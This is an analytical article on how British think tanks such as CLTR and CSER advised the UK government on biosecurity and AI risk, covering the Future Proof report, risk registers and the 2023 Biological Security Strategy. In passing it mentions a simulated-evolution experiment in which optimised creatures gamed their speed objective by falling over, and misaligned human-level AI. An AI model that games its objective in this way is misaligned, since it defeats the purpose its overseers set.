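# How UK biosecurity and resilience advisers brought AI risk to government before the Bletchley summit

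## Government risk planning, the advisers and how influence is judged

Between 2020 and 2023 a small group of British researchers advised the UK government on biological threats and artificial intelligence (AI), two subjects that officials had mostly handled separately. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Biosecurity, which the government calls "biological security", covers protection against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attack. In November 2023 the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Three years earlier, most officials in Whitehall had seen AI mainly as a matter of economic growth and regulation.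 The advisers may have helped make it a matter of national security, and officials may have listened to them because they knew about biological threats. But the change may have come anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Who does what in Whitehall

Downing Street, the prime minister's own office, is small and political and can make a subject a priority within days. The Cabinet Office does the slower work of getting departments to agree. It dates from 1916, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, and it has housed intelligence and national security functions since 1957. Its National Security Secretariat, described on the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page, coordinates security questions across departments and supports the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers. The Cabinet Office also manages the national risk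 assessment and led the rewriting of the biosecurity strategy, so its officials were the most important people for an adviser on rare disasters to reach.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. Before that, the business and culture departments shared a unit responsible for AI policy, the Office for AI. DSIT later housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for advanced models, which ministers have since renamed the AI Security Institute. In July 2026, the government announced that AI strategy and the institute would both move to the Cabinet Office, as reported in Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

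The Ministry of Defence published its own policy on military AI in June 2022. It also funds some biosecurity work abroad, engaging scientists so that they do not use dangerous biology to cause harm. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist who spent much of his career working on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the budget for this work had "basically disappeared" between the 2018 and 2023 biosecurity strategies before coming back (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

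### The classified assessment and the public register

Planning for emergencies starts from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government (2025), reporting to the Covid-19 inquiry, described it as the single authoritative account of the most serious acute risks facing the country. Each risk has a lead department for planning, such as the energy department for a national power cut, and the Cabinet Office coordinates.

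For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2% within a set period, and 5 means a chance above 25%. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives that period as five years for accidents and natural events but two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and international order. Panels of outside experts then challenge the result. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen currently scores 4 for likelihood, a chance of 5 to 25%, and 5 for impact.

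Government risk planning depends heavily on which scenario officials choose. Before Covid-19, the government had ranked pandemics in its top tier of security risks for a decade, yet it had also projected about 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, compared that figure with the actual toll. The committee concluded that the government's assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging events and neglected long-term ones. These two faults mattered most to people who worried about engineered viruses and future AI systems.

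The government also publishes the National Risk Register, which the page for the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes as the "external version" of the classified assessment. In the foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that this edition was the first to draw directly on the classified text, with omissions only for specific reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 edition has 95 entries and still leaves out some highly sensitive areas. A new entry is therefore decent evidence that officials have changed their assessment, but readers can infer very little from a missing one.

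Both documents deal with acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Officials now use a separate method to assess chronic risks, the pressures that build over years. The first published result, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 of them. AI is officially a chronic risk, but the division does not suit it well, because AI is spreading slowly through the economy but could also help someone carry out a sudden cyberattack or biological attack.

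### The advisers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) dates from 2020, according to TIME magazine. Its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked in government and first called it Alpenglow. They thought that ministers neglect larger but more distant dangers because they are busy with urgent business. CLTR calls these dangers "extreme risks" and defines them as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples include natural and AI-engineered pandemics and people gradually handing over important decisions to AI. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also meet the definition, but CLTR currently leaves them to others. It offers officials expertise and what it calls "extra hands".

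CLTR has three policy teams, for AI, biosecurity and risk management. The risk management team is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful for gaining access to officials, since a civil servant with no opinion about superintelligent machines may still want a better way to score rare disasters. In 2023 CLTR had only nine staff, while the UK had roughly half a million civil servants.

The two university centres did more of the underlying research. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival and had its own biosecurity team. CSER, founded in 2012, works on similar questions, including AI and biology. CLTR's task was to bring such research to people who could act on it. *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations*, from a charitable fund that was an early funder of CLTR, said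 that research on the long-run future might not yield enough specific policy proposals, which would be "a major block" for CLTR.

People moved among the three organisations. Cassidy Nelson had co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford before she became CLTR's head of biosecurity policy (*CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*), and Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, came from Cambridge. When all three organisations recommended the same thing to government, their advice was therefore closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

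### What advising consists of

The consultation response is the most open form of advice, because anyone may answer the questions a department publishes. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) contains the answers on a planned resilience strategy that CSER sent to the Cabinet Office in September 2021. In March 2022, *Submission of Evidence to the UK Biosecurity Strategy Call for Evidence* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) proposed a central body for biosecurity. These papers are easy to find and date, but outsiders cannot tell how closely anyone read them.

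After the call for evidence on biosecurity, the Cabinet Office's Biological Security team held a series of roundtables, which involve fewer people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CSER said in a joint statement on the finished strategy that they had taken part in the roundtables.

Experts also give written and oral evidence to Parliament, which is separate from the government. Its committees question ministers and publish recommendations, which ministers answer but need not accept. The Lords inquiry of 2020–21 took 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, with sessions on both AI and biosecurity. Nelson was one of the witnesses, and the committee quoted her in its introduction as saying that the technology for engineering a biological weapon was "rapidly progressing". Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, sat on the committee.

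Most of CLTR's work happened out of public view. Its staff wrote in *Our Work*, a 2024 update, that much of it consisted of workshops, briefings and reports for the government. That spring they had sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks and written a brief for DSIT on how AI developers should manage risk. Advisers who comment on drafts can change the text before it is published.

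In a secondment, an outside specialist works temporarily inside a department, usually while keeping a job elsewhere. The EA Forum profile *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists "expert placements into government" among CLTR's activities. A specialist on placement drafts policy as well as commenting on it, which makes it hard to distinguish adviser from official.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2023

| Date | Event |
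|---|---|
| July 2018 | The government publishes its first Biological Security Strategy. |
| March 2021 | The government publishes the Integrated Review, its overall plan for security, defence and foreign policy. |
| June 2021 | CLTR publishes *Future Proof*, a report with Oxford and Cambridge co-authors that pairs biosecurity with AI. |
| December 2021 | The Lords committee publishes *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. |
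| February 2022 | The Cabinet Office calls for evidence on a new biosecurity strategy. |
| December 2022 | The government publishes its Resilience Framework, which separates acute from chronic risks. |
| April 2023 | The government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce. |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces an AI safety summit. On 12 June the government publishes the new Biological Security Strategy. |
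| October 2023 | CLTR publishes a report on AI and biological weapons. |
| November 2023 | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park. |

Covid-19 and ChatGPT could together explain a good part of what the government did. The table includes neither, and reading it from top to bottom makes the advisers look far-sighted and effective.

### Four tests of influence

To claim that an adviser influenced a policy is to claim that the policy would have been different, or later, without the advice. Four tests help to judge such a claim:

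- Access: were the advisers in the room, or at least in correspondence with the people who decided?
- Textual match: did their wording or their specific proposal appear in the policy?
- Timing: did the advice come before the decision?
- Counterfactual: would the same thing have happened anyway?

An invented case shows how tests of influence can give different results. In March, the Lantern Institute publishes a paper proposing that every hospital hold thirty days of bottled oxygen, which it calls an "oxygen floor". Officials meet its staff in April, and in September the health department orders hospitals to keep an oxygen floor of thirty days. The institute passes the tests of access, match and timing. But a January draft of the order already contains the thirty-day rule under another name, and it refers to shortages the previous winter that led every hospital manager in the country to ask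 for reserves. The institute gave the policy its name but probably contributed nothing else.

Access is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because governments consult widely. While preparing the resilience strategy, the Cabinet Office consulted over 1,000 stakeholders in meetings alone, and they cannot all have shaped it. A textual match counts for more when the wording is unusual or the proposal is precise, since a phrase like "improve coordination" would match almost any submission. Even a precise match can mislead, because advisers and officials who talk all year pick up each other's phrases. Timing can only rule out a claim of influence.

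The counterfactual test matters most and is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what government would have done without the advice. The only evidence is indirect, such as earlier drafts, similar decisions in other countries and other people making the same demand. In its reply to the Lords report of 2021, for example, the UK Government welcomed the recommendations but said it had already identified many of the improvements through internal reviews and reports by other bodies such as the National Audit Office. If that is right, much of what the committee appeared to win was coming anyway. But ministers have their own reasons to prefer that account, since it is uncomfortable to admit that someone else had to point out a failing.

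### Interested accounts and missing records

Claims about CLTR's influence come mostly from CLTR and its funders. Two descriptions of the 2023 biosecurity strategy show how such claims can become stronger when they are presented to donors. In their joint statement, CLTR and CSER wrote that many commitments "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations", which would be true even if officials had reached the same view by themselves. Founders Pledge wrote in *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, its August 2023 recommendation to donors, that the strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". This is a causal claim, but the evidence for it is CLTR's participation, which shows only that CLTR had access.

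This can happen without dishonesty. A think tank that depends on grants has to show results, so it will naturally list the proposals that ministers adopted rather than the ones they ignored. When CLTR announced its 2023 annual report, in a post preserved in Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*, the account of its "achievements and high-impact activity" ended with a fundraising address. Funders also want their choices to look sound. The EA Infrastructure Fund shows its reports to grantees before publication, and when a reader asked in 2021 whether it would publish follow-ups on how the grants had turned out, the answer was "No set plans yet." Such accounts are still useful for finding dates, who met whom and which passages of a policy to check. They are weak evidence of what would have happened without the advisers' work, because that is where the writer has the most to gain and is least able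 to know the answer.

Better evidence is often missing because advice on security tends to be private. Officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them, and an adviser who publishes the conversation may not be invited back. The Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold papers on policymaking as well as on national security. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* warns in a footnote that ministers cannot disclose some of the work. The Lords committee that called the level of secrecy around risk planning "unacceptable and unnecessary" also kept its own advice private. It read a restricted version of the risk assessment and held two private conversations with successive ministers about how to amend it. It disclosed that the conversations took place but published none of its members' advice.

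Formal submissions are overrepresented in the surviving record, though they may have mattered least. A comment on a draft could have changed a great deal without being recorded, so when an adviser hints at such a success, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute it.

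## The 2021 Future Proof report, which paired biosecurity with AI

At least one large piece of this advice is public in full. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which CLTR published on 2 June 2021, asked the government to prepare for disasters on a global scale, starting with biosecurity and AI.

Toby Ord, the first author, was a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. In his book *The Precipice* (2020) he estimated a one in six chance that the next hundred years would bring an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The other lead authors were Mercer and Dannreuther, CLTR's founders. Eight specialists contributed to the chapters. Nelson, Millett and Gregory Lewis, all then at Oxford, worked on biosecurity. Whittlestone worked on AI with Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and Jade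 Leung, an adviser at OpenAI and a CLTR board member. Sam Hilton and Haydn Belfield of CSER covered risk management and research funding.

Ministers had published the Integrated Review in March and promised a resilience strategy, an AI strategy and a review of biosecurity. A spending review was also coming. Future Proof therefore recommended only steps that the government could take within twelve months, and included costs for many of them.

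### What the authors asked for

Ord and colleagues gave each policy area a traffic-light rating: green if the government already worked on it extensively, amber if it did so to a limited degree, and red if the government almost entirely neglected it.

| Area | Rating | Recommendations with a price |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Amber/red | One body responsible for all biological threats (£1 million a year); a leadership council and liaison officer (£1 million a year); a metagenomics prize (£3 million, once) |
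| AI | Amber | Tracking AI progress (£600,000 a year); AI experts in government (£1.5 million a year); stress-testing of AI and computer systems (£200,000 a year) |
| Risk management | Amber | A Chief Risk Officer and supporting units (£8.3 million a year); a team to run disaster exercises (£800,000 a year); a safety authority for defence software (£5 million a year) |
| Research | Green/amber | Free computing power for AI safety and socially useful AI (£35 million a year) |

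Future Proof recommended making a new National Centre for Biosecurity the single biological body. A parliamentary committee had called for such a centre in December 2020, but ministers had declined to commit to it in March 2021. The report also accepted the new UK Health Security Agency as an alternative, provided that the agency looked beyond immediate threats.

Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known pathogens. A doctor who cannot diagnose a patient could send in a sample for about £100. Future Proof argued that in early 2020 such a test would have shown something close to the SARS virus but different enough to be new. The prize was for software that could turn the raw sequences into results a doctor can use. Future Proof also called for every company that makes custom DNA to screen its orders for dangerous pathogens,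 and for the government to regulate the machines that make DNA. It did not cost either measure. Ministers adopted some of these proposals in the 2023 strategy.

On AI, Future Proof called for a team inside government to measure how fast the technology was advancing, and for a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with legislators. Two further proposals concerned defence and had no price attached. One was a public commitment to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The other was a new definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", because the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon in development could do.

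The annual items that Future Proof priced come to £53.4 million. About four-fifths of that is for AI, counting the computing fund and the defence software authority, and only £2 million is for biology, even though the report built its case on a pandemic. These figures overstate the gap, since Future Proof also called for more biosecurity research without pricing it, and medical researchers could have used the computing fund.

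### The argument from Covid-19

The authors did not number their argument, but it has four steps:

1. Covid-19 showed how much an extreme risk can cost.
2. The public is willing to prepare now, and that willingness will fade.
3. Biosecurity and AI are the extreme risks that policymakers neglect most.
4. The government should therefore act on both now.

The cost figure of "over £300 billion" for 2020 alone comes from official forecasts of the government's deficit, which rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion that November. It is good enough as a rough guide to scale, but it measures one year's extra government borrowing rather than the loss to society. It leaves out the deaths and includes money that went straight to workers and firms.

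A bigger difficulty is that Covid-19 was not an extreme risk in the sense *Future Proof* meant. The report notes that researchers often reserve "global catastrophic risk" for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, or nearly 800 million people. Ord himself had said in March 2020 that Covid-19 was not a plausible existential threat, according to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). The pandemic therefore showed that a much milder event could cost hundreds of billions, but not how likely the worse events were.

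The pandemic was better evidence about the government's preparedness. Officials had planned for influenza rather than a coronavirus, and their pandemic strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. They could make the same sort of mistake about any unfamiliar danger, including AI. This part of the argument applies to AI more readily than the £300 billion figure does.

*Future Proof* supported its claim that willingness would fade mainly with an analogy. It said the pandemic had set off a "social immune response", which would weaken as immunity does in a body. Specialists in disease outbreaks did expect this. Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge told peers that Britain probably had only a short time before it slipped back into the "panic and neglect cycle", according to the transcript in the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021). But Rhodes had run CSER, so she was hardly an independent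 check on the report.

The prediction has partly come true. The government had promised its resilience strategy for 2021 but published it in December 2022 as the Resilience Framework, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that a pandemic preparedness framework was still on its way, as Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* records. This may reflect fading interest or just ordinary delay. But the government published a new biosecurity strategy in 2023, two years after *Future Proof* warned that time was short. Officials' interest evidently lasted longer than the public's alarm would suggest, whereas *Future Proof* had treated the two as the same thing.

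The claim of neglect is strongest for biology. Future Proof criticised the Integrated Review for barely mentioning laboratory accidents or biological weapons while giving nuclear weapons far more space. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, gave a more damaging example while questioning witnesses in February 2021. The board overseeing the 2018 biosecurity strategy had apparently met twice in two years. In July 2019, ministers had disbanded the committee it was supposed to report to, because they needed the capacity for Brexit.

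The claim needs narrowing for AI. Ord and colleagues listed the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Council and several other bodies, and praised the government's "laudable proactivity". They thought ministers neglected the range of dangers that worried AI safety researchers, but not bias, transparency and accountability, which already had official attention. The report gave no spending figures for biosecurity or AI. It also did not rate climate change or nuclear war, so its colour ratings cannot show that biology and AI were the most neglected extreme risks. Future Proof makes the more careful claim that the two received "much less attention in policy circles" than climate change and nuclear security.

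Neglect may not have been the only reason for choosing biosecurity and AI. Chivers (2021), a science writer reviewing the report for UnHerd, wrote that it identified the two most likely causes of a global disaster. The report had not given that as its reason, but Ord believed it, and *The Precipice* ranks AI and pandemics as the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe. Neglect was the easier argument to put to government, because an official who rejected Ord's probabilities could still accept that these subjects needed more attention.

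That leaves the conclusion that government should act on both at once. Chivers defended it on cost, putting the proposals at under £50 million a year, which was slightly too low, and calling them a worthwhile bet if there was even a small chance of reducing the damage from a future disaster. Spending £53.4 million a year to avoid a loss of £339 billion breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by about one in 6,300. The argument's weakness is that nearly any proposal to prevent a catastrophe would meet such a low threshold. Future Proof did not estimate how much any of its measures would reduce the risk.

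Future Proof could draw on a history of pandemics to make its case for biosecurity. AI had caused no comparable disaster, so the report relied on signs of progress, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo beating a champion at Go in 2016. It also mentioned, without a reference, a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040. Chivers cited surveys that gave an even chance by 2050, but he was "faintly sceptical" of them because only about a third of the researchers had replied. Most of the report's AI proposals were for learning more, though, and a government that does not know how fast AI is advancing has a good reason to spend £600,000 a year finding out, whether or not it believes Ord's numbers.

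The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, by contrast, concluded from the same pandemic that government should stop trying to forecast and mitigate separate risks and should build general resilience instead. Anyone who agrees has less reason to single out any two risks, though Future Proof's chapter on risk management would still appeal to them.

### Two subjects in one class

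*Future Proof* puts its biosecurity and AI chapters side by side but barely connects them. The biosecurity chapter is about synthetic biology. It describes the risk that someone could build a live virus from scratch with made-to-order DNA, or that a virus could escape from a laboratory. It does not mention AI.

The AI chapter sorts the dangers of existing systems into three groups:

- Misuse: someone uses AI to do harm, for example by making realistic fake videos to disrupt politics.
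- Accidents: a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.
- Structural risks: wide use of AI changes society for the worse, through mass unemployment or by concentrating power in a few companies and states.

The chapter also covers a possible future AI with human-level intelligence whose goals do not match human values. This is the only danger in the chapter large enough to meet the report's definition of an extreme risk. Most of the other examples, such as a car crash, are far smaller, and Future Proof does not explain how such accidents would add up to a global catastrophe. The chapter never mentions biological weapons, even among its examples of misuse.

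Future Proof connects the two fields in only one sentence, in its chapter on research funding. The report urges caution about "gain of function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. It then adds that risky research in other fields, such as AI, deserves "similar caution". The analogy is about how scientists should behave and does not imply that AI makes biology more dangerous.

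*Future Proof* classed both engineered viruses and advanced AI as extreme risks because people were creating them, the technology was moving fast and the worst outcome had no precedent. Its definition of extreme risk follows, in places word for word, the one in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had sent to the Lords committee. The report also proposed some of the same remedies for both risks. A Chief Risk Officer, the central figure in its "three lines of defence" plan for government, would have been responsible for both.

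*Future Proof* could have connected AI and biosecurity more directly. *Cyberbiosecurity*, a paper from 2019, had already linked the use of AI in biotechnology to new kinds of threat, including to the privacy and storage of information. Perhaps the danger of AI-designed pathogens seemed too remote in 2021, or too technical for ministers. By 2025 it was a standard concern. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review from that year, warned that AI tools could "lower the barriers to developing biological weapons". CLTR itself published a report on the subject in October 2023.

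The claim that biosecurity led the government to consider AI risk could mean two different things. Officials may have learned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and begun to treat AI as a security problem because biological weapons already were one. Or Covid-19 may have made officials willing to listen to people who studied rare disasters, who also wanted to talk about AI. *Future Proof* does not make the argument about weapons, so it is no evidence for the first explanation. It is good evidence that the advisers tried to use interest in pandemics to get officials to listen to them about AI.

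Belfield and Stokes paired biosecurity with AI most openly in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, published the same day as the report. They began by crediting the Oxford vaccine with the easing of lockdown that summer, and asked for money for new ways to detect and stop diseases. Then they wrote that Britain needed to "look beyond just biological risks" and should fund research on AI safety. Their examples of risky AI were systems that trade on financial markets or might soon run the electrical grid. The vaccine had shown that publicly supported research can save a country from disaster, and they asked readers to apply that lesson to AI.

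### Reception in Parliament and the press

The report opened with seven endorsements. Five came from sitting parliamentarians: the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse and four peers, Lords Browne, Harris and Rees and Baroness Neville-Jones. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, called it "required reading for policymakers at all levels". Baroness Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's national security committee, thought upgrading risk management to cover extreme risks was "a financial no-brainer".

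None of the seven endorsers mentioned AI. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official, wrote of "biosecurity and other extreme risks", and the rest wrote about extreme risks, threats or resilience in general. A politician could endorse the whole package without saying anything about AI in public. The endorsements show that the authors had access to senior people, but some of them were close colleagues. Rees had co-founded CSER and Browne was a visiting researcher there.

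Journalists paid more attention to AI. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* said the report "should be required reading for leaders around the world". It treated AI and biotechnology as parallel problems, two useful technologies that people could also use to cause harm and that governments would find harder to control than nuclear weapons.

After Covid-19, and with growing interest in the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, Chivers expected readers to accept the danger of an engineered pandemic. He thought they would be harder to convince about AI, which might still seem "too much like science fiction". He spent much of his article explaining how a machine can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. In one experiment, researchers tried to evolve simulated creatures that travelled quickly, and got tall ones that fell over in the right direction.

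Matt Clifford, an investor who later helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, also put biology first when he discussed the report on his podcast. In an episode named *Future Proof* after the report, he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis "with a particular focus on biosecurity". None of the AI chapter's contributors took part.

### The government's response

The government does not appear to have published a reply to *Future Proof*, and was not obliged to. The closest thing to a reply was a speech six weeks later by Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General and the minister responsible for resilience. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Mordaunt (2021) said that preparing only for another pandemic would be a mistake. She wanted officials to follow the work of "organisations like the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on "the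 prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters".

That sentence is remarkable for a minister in 2021, but it is weak evidence that the report influenced Mordaunt. She named neither *Future Proof* nor CLTR. Her warning against preparing "to fight the last battle again" resembles the warning in *Future Proof* against "fighting the last war", but the phrase is a cliché. The government had already promised a resilience strategy in March, before the report came out. Mordaunt had also just given evidence to the Lords committee, where Rees and Browne could have brought up the Oxford institute. AI was a small part of her speech. The catastrophes she listed included terrorist attacks, power failures, floods and severe space weather, and the danger she called "truly existential" was climate change.

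Ord and Dannreuther welcomed the speech that same week in *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, writing that the government "seems to have understood" the need to prepare for the full range of threats. Their first request was for DNA screening. They mentioned AI only in a list of threats and in a reference to the coming AI strategy, although the report they were promoting had a full chapter on AI.

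The Lords committee's report that December looked like a larger success. It recommended a Chief Risk Officer and a longer horizon for the national risk assessment. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford had recently proposed both. But *Future Proof* was only one way those ideas could have reached the committee. Millett had given evidence in December 2020, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020). Nelson had described a national biosecurity institute and metagenomics to the same members four months before the report came out. The committee heard about AI and biosecurity as separate case studies, as *Future Proof* had presented them.

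The advisers tried again on 7 February 2022, when the resilience strategy was still unfinished. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) wrote *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* on behalf of all three organisations, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signing for CSER. The paper quoted Mordaunt's sentence as a sign of progress and noted that the government's first National AI Strategy had acknowledged the long-term risk from AI that does not share human goals. The paper still discussed pandemics and AI in separate paragraphs, with separate remedies. For biology, it repeated the call for a National Centre for Biosecurity. For AI, it called for better tracking of progress and more technical experts in government, as *Future Proof* had proposed eight months earlier.

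## The 2023 Biological Security Strategy

On 16 February 2022, the Cabinet Office published a call for evidence on a biosecurity strategy to replace the one from 2018. The advisers were in a stronger position here than on the resilience strategy because several of them specialised in biosecurity, which is a small field.

### How officials prepared the strategy

The UK Government's 2022 call for evidence, *Biological Security Strategy*, covered disease outbreaks in people, animals and plants, drug-resistant infections, biological attacks, and accidents or misuse in research. Officials asked whether Britain should have "a single accountable role or body" for every kind of biological threat, as *Future Proof* had recommended the previous summer. They also asked what the main threats would be in five and ten years' time and what Britain could learn from other countries, but they did not ask about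 AI.

By 1 April they had 61 replies on behalf of 118 people and organisations. Universities and research bodies made up almost half of the total and industry about a fifth, according to the UK Government's summary, also titled *Biological Security Strategy* (2022). Most replies were about natural disease. On the single body, 54% gave no answer and 31% were in favour, so about two-thirds of those who took a view supported it. Critics worried that it would add bureaucracy or dilute expertise.

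CLTR responded to the call for evidence, as did the Royal Society of Biology (2022), which represents biologists in general, and at least two groups from Cambridge: Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, and Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland (2022), in *Submission of Evidence for the Biological Security Strategy Call for Evidence*. Responding to the call doesn't prove much about a group's access to government.

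The roundtables with the Biological Security team are better evidence. *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) is a joint statement by CLTR and CSER that Piers Millett also signed. It does not say who else attended the roundtables or which drafts, if any, were discussed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular passage changed as a result.

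Officials had planned to publish the strategy in autumn 2022, but they published it on 12 June 2023, after Britain had changed prime minister twice. CLTR kept pressing the government in the meantime, including in a February 2023 *Financial Times* opinion piece that called for a proper implementation plan.

### Four pillars, 15 outcomes and £1.5 billion

The Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030, and a world leader in "responsible innovation", meaning research that takes account of the harm it might do. It keeps the four pillars of the 2018 strategy and divides 15 outcomes among them.

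| Pillar | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Understand | A "Biothreats Radar" that pools data on threats for ministers; common standards for sharing data; a public information campaign; regular exercises |
| Prevent | Responsible innovation; keeping biological weapons from states and terrorists; less spread of disease, pests and drug resistance; a secure border |
| Detect | A National Biosurveillance Network; faster rollout of diagnostic tests; better forensics for tracing a pathogen to its source |
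| Respond | International coordination; tested response plans; vaccines and treatments within 100 days; the ability to clean up a contaminated site |

Three "enablers" run across the pillars: leadership inside government, a strong science base and industry, and work with other countries.

Much of the strategy covers less extreme risks than those that concerned CLTR. The UK Government estimated the lifetime cost of Covid-19 to the public finances at £376 billion, but the same list included the costs of invasive species (nearly £1.9 billion a year) and foot-and-mouth disease. The strategy also has long passages on plant health, border checks and drug-resistant infections. Founders Pledge told donors that the strategy had relied on CLTR's expertise, but that could have been true of only some parts of it.

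The figure of £1.5 billion a year comes from the UK Government's press release *Dowden*, published the same day as the strategy, and does not appear in the strategy itself. Officials wrote in the release that "spending now" came to more than £1.5 billion each year, which could include long-running programmes. They also called it "unprecedented investment", and Dowden spoke of "our £1.5 billion investment per year", as though the money were new.

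The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) at first accepted the more generous reading. Its first statement, *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*, described the sum as an investment that accompanied the strategy. In CLTR's fuller response that week, Rose and colleagues praised the government for allocating the money but added that it was "not clear whether this is newly allocated funding". The press release has no breakdown that would settle the question, but the words "spending now" suggest that much of the money was already in departmental budgets.

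The press release also quotes four people on the merits of the strategy. Three held government posts: Dowden, the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, and Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency. The fourth, Nelson, called the strategy "much-needed" and asked for "sustained resourcing and prioritisation". She had presumably heard what was in it beforehand, since her comment was ready for the launch. Ministers benefited from showing that an independent expert approved, and her think tank, which had nine staff, benefited from appearing beside the heads of national agencies.

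### Parliament's earlier recommendations

Others had asked for a better biosecurity strategy before the advisers did. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry in July 2019, months before Covid-19 was identified. A general election cut the inquiry short, and the committee resumed it in 2020, using the pandemic as a case study.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2020) found "a striking absence of leadership" on biological security. Jonathan Shaw, a retired major general, had compared Whitehall to a Polo mint, with a hole at the centre. The government had held only one top-tier national exercise on a disease outbreak in the previous decade, Exercise Cygnus in 2016. It involved more than 950 people but did not test how the country would detect an outbreak. The 2018 strategy did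 not mention Cygnus.

The committee made 15 recommendations. Ministers replied early in 2021, and their response is reprinted in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021). They accepted few outright and said it would be "unwise" to commit to a new approach before they had learnt all the lessons of the pandemic. By then the committee's chair, Beckett, had also written to the prime minister about the Integrated Review in *The Integrated Review and biosecurity* (2020).

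The committee and the advisers had a few links. The committee cited Nelson's written evidence from 2019, along with many other submissions, on research that people could misuse. Baroness Neville-Jones, a committee member, later endorsed *Future Proof*. But the committee received 31 submissions and heard ten witnesses in its second inquiry, so it does not seem to have simply passed on one group's ideas.

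The advisers had access to government on each of the four proposals traced below, and they had made their case before the strategy appeared. The proposals differ in how closely the final text matches them and in who else was asking for them, and these differences help in judging what the advisers achieved.

### Ministerial ownership and the leadership council

Ministers made the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, responsible for the strategy. Dowden, who held the post at the time, was to report to Parliament every year. A senior official would oversee the work until 2030, and a new Cabinet Office unit would coordinate departments.

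Rose and colleagues listed this commitment first among those that reflected their organisations' recommendations, but it is much closer to what the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy recommended in 2020. The committee had called for annual reports to Parliament by a responsible minister, "such as the Chancellor of the Duchy of ...". It also wanted a task force in the Cabinet Office. The government's press release calls the new unit a "Task Force", although the strategy names it the Biological Security Coordination Unit. The committee had wanted the annual report to cover all the gravest national risks, whereas Dowden's was to cover only biological ones.

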